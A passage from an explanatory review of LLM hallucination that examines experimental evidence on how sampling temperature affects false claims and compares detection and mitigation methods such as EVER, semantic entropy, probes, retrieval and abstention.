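Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. They describe a system that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates. OpenAI likewise writes that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". This reply is correct if a hallucination must contain an unsupported claim, since "I don't know" makes no claim about the question. Even for base models, "inevitable"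 is a little strong, because the theorem concerns sampling, and greedy decoding could in principle make a model with a modest tendency to abstain do so consistently.

The database system avoids hallucination by never going beyond what its makers put into it, and Das and Srivastava found no other way to avoid it completely in their framework. A useful model, however, has to answer questions when it is fairly sure but not certain. If it is calibrated and answers whenever its confidence is above 90%, up to one in ten of its answers will still be false.

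A model can lower its hallucination rate by abstaining more, but it then answers fewer questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models' knowledge of people, places and other topics. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the topics correctly, but Llama abstained more often and hallucinated on 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B declined 55.9% of the questions, which *KGHaluBench* says severely limits its usefulness.

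## What experiments on temperature and hallucination have found

In theory, a low temperature removes false claims that come from sampling an unlikely token and keeps those that the model ranks first. The theory does not predict how common either kind of error is, so researchers have to run the same model on the same questions at several temperatures and count the errors.

Experiments on temperature test the belief that randomness makes hallucination worse. In their survey, Ji and colleagues conjectured that deliberately added randomness makes text less predictable and therefore more likely to contain unsupported claims. They cited Dziri and colleagues, who had found that hallucination increased with top-k sampling. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) still lists the random choice of tokens among the influences on hallucination while a model is running.

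### Early results for and against

The best early support for the belief came from Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. They had models continue an opening sentence, then counted the names, dates and similar items in the continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The models had only been pretrained and were not chatbots, and each was tested with both greedy decoding and top-p sampling at $p=0.9$. The table gives results for true opening sentences.

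| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported items, sampling | Unsupported items, greedy | Repetition, sampling | Repetition, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 0.2% | 33.1% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 0.1% | 19.4% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 0.1% | 15.9% |

Greedy decoding lowered the error rate by 12 to 15 percentage points at every model size, but it also made the models repeat themselves. Given a sentence about lung cancer, the largest model produced an estimate of new US cases and then repeated it until it reached the length limit. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from this repetition, because a model that keeps repeating its first sentence never produces later ones that would need new facts.

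Greedy decoding did not prevent errors that the model ranked as most likely. When the opening sentence falsely said that drinking too much alcohol can prevent cancer, the greedy continuation added that eating too much red meat, sugar or fat can also prevent it. In the largest model's greedy text, 28.0% of the items were unsupported after false openings, compared with 20.9% after true ones.

Later work suggests that the best way to pick tokens depends on the subject. *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) tested a method that picks the most likely token when the model is confident and picks randomly otherwise, and another that reduces randomness towards the end of each sentence. The first did well on biomedicine and science, and the second on science, education and general questions.

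On multiple-choice problems, however, temperatures between 0 and 1.0 made almost no difference to accuracy. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 100 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. Each model answered every question ten times at each of 11 temperatures in this range. No model's accuracy changed significantly, nor did GPT-3.5's on a set of 1,000 questions ($p = 0.40$). Above 1.0, GPT-3.5's text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy fell to zero at about 1.6.

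Renze and Guven's result is weaker evidence of no effect than it seems. Most of the models became slightly less accurate as the temperature rose, and the statistical test was poorly suited to detecting a small decline because it treated the results at each temperature as if they came from a different set of questions. The questions were the same throughout, so a test that compared results on the same question across temperatures would have been more sensitive.

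On two of the ten exams in the larger set, GPT-3.5 at temperature zero tended to get each question either always right or always wrong. At higher temperatures, it got more of the questions right on some attempts and wrong on others. Gains on some questions roughly cancelled losses on others, so average accuracy hardly changed.

*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) objects that Renze and Guven tested no models designed for long reasoning and averaged over different styles of prompt. The first objection is correct. The second is only partly fair, because Renze and Guven also reported separate results for five prompt styles with GPT-3.5 and found no significant effect of temperature in any of them. A more basic limitation is that they scored only the final choice, so a model that invented a fact in its reasoning would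 still be marked correct if it picked the right letter.

### Answers that depend on a document

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models on questions about documents. The experiment used 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them in the documents and questions the models read. A program wrote the documents from a database of made-up facts, so Roig could score the answers without a human or AI judge. The documents for a question totaled about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, and each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each setting.

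Two of Roig's measures roughly match the two types of hallucination in Ji and colleagues' survey. "Grounding" is accuracy on questions that a single document answers. A wrong answer usually contradicts the document, which makes it an intrinsic hallucination. However, a refusal would also count as wrong. "Fabrication" is the error rate on questions about things the documents never mention or details a particular document leaves out. An invented answer to one of these questions is an extrinsic hallucination in the source sense.

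The experiment covered 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware type. The table shows how many did best at temperature zero.

| Measure | Best at temperature 0 | Best at 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Grounding | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Fabrication (lowest rate) | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

The table does not support Roig's conclusion, drawn from the last two rows, that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models, because it compares one setting with the best of three others. If temperature had no effect, temperature zero would come first by chance in about a quarter of the 90 configurations, or 22 or 23. It had the lowest fabrication rate in 42. The other three settings shared the remaining 48, an average of 16 each, so temperature zero was probably the best single choice on this measure too. The configurations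 are also not independent, since many of them involve the same model.

The differences between temperatures were small. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points, though the gap for Llama 3.1 405B was 7.9 points. At 200,000 tokens, most gaps were below 2 points.

Roig's published rates also show that a user would gain little by choosing a temperature specifically to reduce fabrication. At 32,000 tokens, the median difference between a model's fabrication rate in its most accurate configuration and its lowest rate at any temperature and on any hardware is 0.2 percentage points. The largest difference is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of these differences are probably noise, since two servers with the same type of chip differed by 2.4 points when running one of the Qwen3 models at temperature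 zero.

Raising the temperature increases fabrication in some cases and reduces it in others. DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate rose from 7.7% at temperature zero to 9.8% at 1.0 when it was given 128,000 tokens of documents on one type of hardware. The choice of model mattered far more than temperature. At 32,000 tokens, each model's lowest fabrication rate ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78.3% for a small Granite model.

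The evidence that temperature zero causes endless loops is much clearer. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14.1% of its answers at temperature zero, 6.3% at 0.7 and 2.1% at 1.0. With 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 failed to finish 4.6% of its answers at zero and 0.1% at 1.0. An endless loop may not contain a false claim, but the risk of one is a good reason not to default to temperature zero for very long documents.

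Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, and another company, Signal65, provided most of the computing hardware. Neither company has an obvious interest in favouring a particular temperature. A more relevant limitation is that Roig also designed the test. Roig acknowledges that nobody has replicated the findings with a different one.

A much smaller experiment, *Grounded Optimization* (2026), had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano rewrite personal documents and used a program to detect material that should not have been there. The program found 62 problems at temperature zero, 53 at 0.3, 43 at 0.7 and 45 at 1.0. The published averages imply only 25 rewrites at each temperature, and the standard deviation of the number of problems per document was larger than the average, so the lower counts at higher temperatures could easily be due to chance.

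When the researchers added safeguards against hallucination, the trend reversed, and problems rose from 3 at temperature zero to 6 at 1.0. *Grounded Optimization* suggests that the model follows its instructions less well at higher temperatures. That is plausible, but three extra problems are very little evidence for it.

### Answers from memory

Temperature also had very little effect in a harder test without a source document. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions for *HALLUHARD* on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. In each conversation, a second model then asked the tested model two follow-up questions. The tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims, except in programming. An automatic judge looked up the source, reading the full text where it could, and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not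 support it.

In one example of this strictness, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA was designed to use questions whose answers should not change, so the claim counted as a hallucination even though the reference was accurate.

The next table gives average hallucination rates across the four subjects. All the models were recent when the paper came out in February 2026, but newer ones have since surpassed them.

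| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76.8% | Not tested |
| GLM-4.7, with reasoning | 77.1% | Not tested |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 80.1% | Not tested |

Fan and colleagues chose difficult subjects, and even a true claim fails if the model attaches the wrong source to it, so these rates do not mean that most of what the models write in ordinary use is false. However, unsupported content was a bigger problem than wrong references. On research questions, the content was unsupported for 83.9% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims, while the reference was faulty for 38.6%.

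Fan and colleagues repeated the test at different temperatures for two of the models, without web search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 at 0 | Claude Opus 4.5 at 1.0 | GLM-4.7 at 0 | GLM-4.7 at 0.6 | GLM-4.7 at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 46.1% | 67.7% | 64.6% | 69.4% |
| Research | 84.0% | 82.2% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 84.7% | 90.9% | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 25.2% | 59.2% | 60.3% | 57.5% |
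| Average | 60.0% | 59.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.5% |

Each model's average moved by 0.4 percentage points. The changes within subjects were larger but had no consistent direction. The judge checked at most 1,500 claims per subject outside programming, which would give a margin of error of two or three points for law if the claims were independent. Claims from the same conversation are not independent, so the true margin is wider. The test could therefore have missed a small effect, but an improvement as large as the one Lee and colleagues found would have been obvious.

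Fan and colleagues also cite a medical study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), who planted false details in clinical prompts and found that setting the temperature to zero did not significantly reduce hallucination. This is unsurprising, because a false detail in the prompt can make the most probable continuation one that accepts it. Temperature also had little effect on GPT-4's false explanations, which followed from an initial wrong "Yes" or "No".

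### The same false answer at higher temperatures

If a model strongly prefers a false answer, random sampling will usually produce it too. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured how often this happens. They asked models 22,267 short factual questions with greedy decoding and picked out the confident errors, defined as wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. (The average is a geometric mean, so raising it to the power of the number of tokens gives the probability of the whole answer.) They took 1,000 of these errors from two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and drew ten new answers to each question at several temperatures.

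| Temperature | Same false answer, Mistral | Same false answer, Qwen | Correct answer, Mistral | Correct answer, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the models still repeated the same false answer more than 80% of the time. Even at 0.7, most of the new answers were also false, and only about 7% of Mistral's and 6% of Qwen's contained the correct answer.

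The correct answer became more common as the temperature rose, but the researchers had selected questions that the models got wrong at temperature zero, so random sampling could only help. The result therefore does not show that a high temperature improves accuracy in general. A fair comparison would also include questions that the models got right at temperature zero, where sampling could only hurt.

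The repetition rates are also hard to reconcile with the confidence threshold. The reference answers averaged 4.5 tokens. A false answer of that length with an average token probability of 0.95 has an overall probability of:

$$0.95^{4.5} \approx 0.79$$

Sampling at $T=1$ should therefore repeat the error about 79% of the time, and more often at lower temperatures. The table lists only 44% for Mistral and 50% for Qwen at $T=1$. Huang, Li and colleagues describe these figures in one place as the share of new answers that repeat the error, and in another as the share of errors that recur. If an error had to recur in several of the ten answers to count, the rates would be lower. The general pattern is believable, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

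One paper's main claim is that post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, causes many confident errors. The paper compared five pretrained models with their chat versions. The pretrained models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, while the chat versions made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

Chat versions are also more confident when they are right, so a fairer measure is the share of wrong answers among those above the confidence threshold. For Mistral-7B, this share rose from about 4% in the pretrained model to 25% in the chat version.

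The size of the increase is doubtful because the paper's tables are inconsistent. In one, Qwen3-8B makes 50 confident errors before post-training and 1,768 afterwards. In another, which breaks down the same questions by source, the totals are 92 and 924. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls after post-training in the first table but rises on both sets of questions in the second. Confident errors increase sharply in both tables, so the reported increase is probably real.

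Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the intermediate versions. The pretrained model made 63 confident errors. The number rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences between answers, and 852 after training that rewarded answers a program could verify as correct. Its answers stayed about three tokens long, so length does not explain the increase.

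### Why the results differ

Post-training may explain why Lee and colleagues saw a large benefit from greedy decoding in 2022 while Fan and colleagues saw almost none in 2026. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 8B spread its probability for the first token of an answer about as widely as if 38 tokens were equally likely. In the final version of Tülu 3, this number had fallen to about 7. (These numbers are $e^H$, where $H$ is the published entropy, a standard measure of this spread.) Post-training thus acts much like lowering the temperature, and leaves less randomness for a lower setting to remove.

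If a model assigns its top answer a probability of 0.95, sampling at $T=1$ produces a different answer only 5% of the time, so switching to greedy decoding can change accuracy by at most five percentage points, whether the top answer is true or false. If that probability is only 0.4, accuracy could change by up to 60 points. However, none of these experiments tested pretrained and chat versions of the same model at several temperatures, so this explanation for the difference remains a hypothesis.

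Results also depend on what the model has learned. Many of the questions in *HALLUHARD* are about details that seldom appear in training data, and a low temperature cannot help much when a model has no basis for choosing between candidate answers. Temperature also matters little for facts that a model has learned well. Its effect should be largest where the model assigns a slightly higher probability to one of several plausible answers, and an average over many questions can hide that effect.

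Longer answers give a model more chances to draw an unlikely token, so temperature should matter more for a paragraph than for a single name. This may partly explain why results differed between Lee and colleagues' continuations and the multiple-choice tests. But length alone cannot account for the results, because the answers in *HALLUHARD* were also long and temperature hardly affected their error rate.

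The experiments also measure different things. *HALLUHARD* measures the share of claims that are unsupported, so an answer with twice as many claims and twice as many errors gets the same score. A model does better on Roig's fabrication measure if it declines to answer, but on the multiple-choice tests it scores only by choosing the right letter. If a change in temperature made a model decline more often, its score could therefore improve on Roig's measure and worsen on the multiple-choice tests.

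Most of these comparisons tested temperatures only up to 1.0, although Renze and Guven took GPT-3.5 to 1.6 and Huang, Li and colleagues resampled confident errors at up to 1.2. A finding that temperature has little effect between 0 and 1.0 does not show that answers will be good at 1.5. Roig tested no temperatures between 0 and 0.4, so a setting of 0.1 or 0.2 might avoid some of the loops that occur at zero without losing accuracy.

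### What the experiments have not separated

No experiment described here varied only the temperature and had people label every false claim as intrinsic or extrinsic. Roig's two measures come closest, but they use different questions, so they cannot show whether changing the temperature would turn contradictions into additions within the same answer. A summary could contain fewer wrong dates but more invented background at one temperature than at another, and a single hallucination rate would not show that difference.

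The experiments have not measured how many hallucinations come from chance in sampling and how many from the model's own ranking of possible outputs. Researchers would need to ask each question once with greedy decoding and many times with random sampling, including questions that the model gets right. They could then count both the true answers that sampling makes false and the false answers that it corrects. *The Alignment Paradox* counts only the corrections, and only for confident errors. Refusals would need a separate count, because replacing a false answer with "I don't know" is an improvement but not a correct answer.

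Outside researchers cannot run such an experiment on some of the most widely used models. Fan and colleagues could not set the temperature for OpenAI's GPT models, and they left Gemini at its default of 1.0 on Google's advice. Researchers can run the full comparison on open-weight models. With those that have published intermediate versions, such as Tülu 3, they could also test whether the effect of temperature shrinks with each stage of post-training.

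## What detects and reduces each type of hallucination

How a hallucination can be detected depends on its type. A reader can catch an intrinsic hallucination, such as a wrong approval date, by checking the output against Ji and colleagues' Ebola text, without knowing anything about vaccines. The same check shows that the claim about Chinese trials was added, but the reader needs outside evidence to tell whether it is true. Checking an answer to a question with no source document always requires outside evidence. When none is available, the main remaining clue is the model's uncertainty.

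### EVER

EVER, a method Kang and colleagues published in 2023, checks each sentence before the model writes the next one, so an early mistake is less likely to cause others. It handles intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently.

In one example, a model writes that Shin Jea-hwan is an artistic gymnast, born on 2 November 1998 and raised by travelling circus performers. The model then lists the details that could be wrong and turns each into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is Shin Jea-hwan an artistic gymnast?" It uses search results to answer each question "true", "false" or "not enough information". These labels correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral, with the search results as the premise.

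"False" means the hallucination is intrinsic, and the model corrects the detail to match the evidence. "Not enough information" means it is extrinsic, and the model rewrites the whole sentence, then checks the new version. If a detail still lacks support, EVER marks the sentence "not sure" in a long text, or declines to answer if the user wanted a short answer. For example, if the search results gave a different birthday and didn't mention a circus, the model would change the date and either remove the mention of the circus or flag it.

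In EVER, the "source" is evidence that the program finds after the model writes the sentence. So a wrong birthday recalled from memory counts as intrinsic in EVER, but would be extrinsic under the definition in *HalluLens*.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 183 people. The scores below give the percentage of claims that an automatic fact-checker found to be supported.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
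|---|---|---|
| No checking, no search | 71.8 | 36.8 |
| EVER, with the model answering the questions from memory | 75.2 | 46.7 |
| EVER, with search results | 94.5 | 76.9 |
| Search before writing, no checking | 92.7 | 79.4 |
| Search before writing, then EVER with search results | 95.8 | 86.4 |

Checking from memory helped GPT-3.5 Turbo only slightly, presumably because a model that never learned a birthday can't supply it when asked again. Most of the improvement came from retrieved evidence. Searching before writing alone brought GPT-3.5 Turbo to 92.7. EVER added about three points to that score, and seven points for the weaker Llama model.

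However, evidence does not help much if a system uses it badly. RRAR, an older method that searches and makes corrections only after the text is complete, brought GPT-3.5 Turbo to just 74.3. Kang and colleagues had to adapt RRAR to their own search engine and models, so this comparison may be a little unfair to it. EVER is also slow, taking between two and just over three minutes per biography with GPT-3.5 Turbo, depending on the version.

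They also had people examine 300 details that EVER had labelled "not enough information":

| What the annotators found | Share |
|---|---|
| The evidence did not mention the detail | 65% |
| The evidence was relevant, but a verdict needed further inference | 15% |
| The claim was subjective | 9% |
| The label was wrong, because the evidence did support or contradict the detail | 11% |

One subjective claim was that the footballer Bobo Baldé had left "a lasting impact on the football world". No search could settle that, so a warning is about the best a program can do. An example in the inference group called a boxer one of the most dominant featherweight champions in history, while the evidence ranked him eighth in the world at his weight. (That one looks fairly subjective too.)

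The breakdown does not show how many of the unmentioned details were true. A "not sure" flag describes the evidence rather than whether the sentence is true, so a reader who deletes every flagged sentence will lose some correct ones. EVER will also approve a false claim if the page it finds is wrong, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Asking the same question ten times

When a program has no evidence to check an answer against, it can still ask the model the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. The best-known method of this kind is semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on questions about trivia, biology, arithmetic and other subjects.

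The method samples ten answers at a temperature of 1 and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. A second language model makes these judgements. In the simpler of two versions, the program then counts the answers in each group and computes:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the ten answers that fall into group $k$. The result is 0 if all ten mean the same thing and about 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. The next table shows four cases with invented counts. The question about sotorasib, a cancer drug, comes from Farquhar and colleagues, and the right answer is KRAS G12C.

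| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| When is a certain private person's birthday? | Ten different dates | 2.30 |
| What is the target of sotorasib? | G12C six times, G12D four times | 0.67 |
| What is the capital of France? | Paris, in ten wordings | 0 |
| Who owns Bell Labs? | Google, in ten wordings | 0 |

For sotorasib, the score is $-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$. The first two scores correctly indicate unreliable answers. The last two are identical, although Paris is correct and Google is not, so a program that uses only the scores cannot distinguish a fact the model has learned from a mistake it always makes.

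Farquhar and colleagues say that their method, semantic entropy, targets only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They call these answers "confabulations", but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses the same word for errors that never go away, which semantic entropy misses.

AUROC measures how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer.

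The grouping can fail when correct answers differ in detail. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a hallucination.

For longer texts, the method works like EVER but resamples answers instead of searching. A program splits a biography into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and has the model answer each question three more times. If the new answers disagree with one another or with the original claim, the claim is suspect.

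### Why detection needs a temperature above zero

At temperature zero, all ten answers would be the same, apart from small server variations, and every question would score 0. Low temperatures weaken the signal in the same way. Suppose a model gives G12C a probability of 0.6 and G12D 0.4 at $T=1$, and a single token decides between them.

| Temperature | Probability of G12C | Chance that all ten answers agree |
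|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 84% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Using two temperatures avoids this problem. Farquhar and colleagues generated the answer they graded at temperature 0.1 and the ten samples for the entropy at temperature 1. This method requires generating ten extra answers to every question.

Another option takes less compute. It uses the token probabilities that many services report at $T=1$ regardless of the sampling temperature. Moslonka and colleagues average the entropy of these probabilities over the tokens of a single answer, so they don't need to resample. They also trained a version on labelled answers to give weight to the most uncertain tokens, because one doubtful token, such as a digit in a date, can have little effect on the average for a long, otherwise confident answer.

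### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. Its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong answers looked more certain than the right ones. The low scores are partly a result of the test's design, because the researchers selected wrong answers that did not vary, while some of the right answers did.

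But other kinds of detector also struggled. A probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on the repeated errors when tested on the kind of questions it had trained on. Tan and colleagues raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93 by having a second language model read the answer and adding a probe of that model's activity. The improvement makes sense if different models seldom share fixed mistakes. The method requires labelled examples and access to both models' internal activity, which rules out most commercial chatbots.

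*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues that without outside knowledge, a detector can measure only the model's confidence or consistency. It compared several detectors' scores for right and wrong answers, and for answers that stayed the same or changed when the prompt changed. The scores tracked consistency much better than correctness.

Rewording a question can expose some errors that persist under resampling. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and five decoding settings, and separated errors that at least one variation corrected from those that no variation corrected. About ten paraphrases were enough to classify the errors consistently. In a re-evaluation of 14 published methods, the errors that no variation corrected were the hardest to detect and fix.

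A single right answer among so many attempts is weak evidence that a model knows something, since a model guessing among a few options will sometimes be right. Wrong answers to every phrasing are more informative, and they mean there is little point in adjusting the prompt or the temperature. Few researchers check whether a model fails on every phrasing. Of the 91 papers in the survey, 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and most of those had never tried rephrasing the question first.

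Another approach, used in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), is to train a model to vary its answers more, so that its mistakes are less uniform. Before this training, a model consistently said the Denver Broncos wore orange at Super Bowl 50. Afterwards, its answers included crimson. Both are wrong, as the team wore white, but the disagreement can now be detected.

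### The best temperature for a detector

Raising the temperature produces more disagreement among sampled answers, but in *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) it made almost no difference to how well semantic entropy detected errors. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.816 at a temperature of 0.6, 0.826 at 0.8 and 0.821 at 1.0. SelfCheckGPT, another resampling method, improved slightly over the same range, from 0.842 to 0.874.

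Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested a wider range of temperatures, from 0.3 to 1.2, and got less consistent results. Their classifier combines disagreement between samples with token probabilities. On HotpotQA, where each question requires combining several facts, its AUROC rose from 0.634 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, it fell from 0.700 to 0.461 over the same range.

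One AmbigQA question asks how many people sit on the jury in a criminal trial. Depending on the jurisdiction, 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable, so samples can disagree without any of them being wrong. This may partly explain why extra randomness hurt, although chance could easily have affected the result because the set had only about 200 questions.

Standard semantic entropy did much worse on a newer model, GPT-5.4. With ten samples per question (20 for a set of handwritten cheques), it scored between 0.48 and 0.62 across seven datasets, compared with 0.79 in 2024. Pawar and colleagues found that the samples often all fell into one group even when the answer was a hallucination. This happened for 39% of hallucinated answers on AmbigQA and 99% on a set of financial summaries.

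Some of this agreement may be an artefact of how Pawar and colleagues grouped answers. They used a numerical measure of similarity instead of testing whether each answer entailed the other. Two summaries that differ in a single figure would probably count as the same, and so might "December 15, 2021" and "December 15, 2022". The entailment test would have put those dates in separate groups. Still, post-training concentrates probability on fewer answers, so resampling probably works less well on recent chatbots than it did on Llama 2.

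Token probabilities worked better. A measure of how much GPT-5.4's confidence varied between samples scored between 0.56 and 0.81 on the same seven datasets. No method was best on every dataset, and on each one the leading method's margin of error overlapped with at least one other method's.

### Uncertainty when there is a source

Resampling works well for detecting hallucinations in answers from memory, because a model that lacks a fact tends to invent a different one each time. It works much less well for answers about a supplied text. Hajji and colleagues compared detectors on both. Semantic entropy, which measures how much resampled answers differ in meaning, was the best detector for obscure Wikipedia facts and nonexistent species and medicines. But it scored only 0.47 for a Qwen model when the supplied passage contradicted itself and the question therefore had no answer, because the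 model tends to give the same wrong answer each time for such passages.

Measures based on attention did better on the same self-contradictory passages. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. If a model gives little attention to the passage while answering a question about it, the answer may come from memory or be made up. A measure built on this idea scored 0.72. That score may be somewhat high, since Hajji and colleagues adjusted one of the measure's parameters to maximise the score on the test sets.

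*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* covers 46 uncertainty measures on three small models from 2023. Most helped detect hallucinations in short factual answers but were close to chance at detecting whether a response was faithful to its source. For Llama 2 13B, the best predictor of unfaithfulness was response length, with an AUROC of 0.75. The hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% in the longest fifth.

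The same study separated contradictions of the source from baseless additions, the distinction Ji and colleagues originally drew. The uncertainty measures ranked in nearly the same order for both types. How well a measure works seems to depend more on whether the model was working from a text or from memory than on whether the faulty claim contradicts the text or goes beyond it. When the source is available, it is better to compare the output with it directly, because that comparison distinguishes the two types and does not depend on the model's confidence.

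### Retrieval

Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt. This supplies facts that the model never learned, which no temperature setting can do. Web search roughly halved the hallucination rate of even a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, in the *HALLUHARD* tests.

As the remaining errors show, a model can contradict or embellish the text that retrieval gives it. The Llama responses that became less faithful with length all had a source to work from. A model may also answer when the retrieved text does not contain the answer. Hajji and colleagues scored a Mistral model's answers for agreement with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.86 when the passage contained the answer and 0.27 when it did not. The model's internal uncertainty was higher when the answer was missing, but it still produced incorrect answers.

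Retrieval also seems to help least where it is most needed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* found that errors that persisted through every rephrasing remained the hardest to correct, even with outside knowledge.

Still, a retrieved document makes errors easier to find. When a model gives a false birthday from memory, the reader has no source to check it against. If the model was given a document with the right date, the same mistake is an intrinsic hallucination, which a reader or a program like EVER can catch by comparing the answer with the document.

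### Abstention

A system can also decline to answer when the uncertainty score is high. Farquhar and colleagues found that declining the questions with the highest semantic entropy raised accuracy on the rest, but this also withholds some right answers. If a calibrated model gives its top answer a 60% probability on each of 100 questions, declining them all prevents about 40 wrong answers and withholds about 60 right ones. Declining is then worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

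When Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro abstain after two conflicting answers, its accuracy on SimpleQA fell for this reason. Ambiguous questions can lower accuracy further, because a system that abstains when its answers disagree would refuse the jury question even if every sampled answer was correct somewhere.

Abstention based on resampling also does not prevent confident errors. The system would answer "Google" to the question about Bell Labs, since all ten samples agree. Some of the detectors' apparent success comes from responses in which the model had already said it was unsure, which a user can see without a detector. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, detection methods gave these responses higher scores than confident false ones.

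How strict a detector should be depends on who handles the answers it flags. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY measured how many hallucinations each detector caught when the share of good answers it could wrongly flag was limited to between 1% and 15%. Raising the limit from 5% to 15% caught many more hallucinations on finance questions and handwritten cheques, but hardly any more on financial summaries, where a stricter threshold would mostly have sent correct summaries to a human reviewer.
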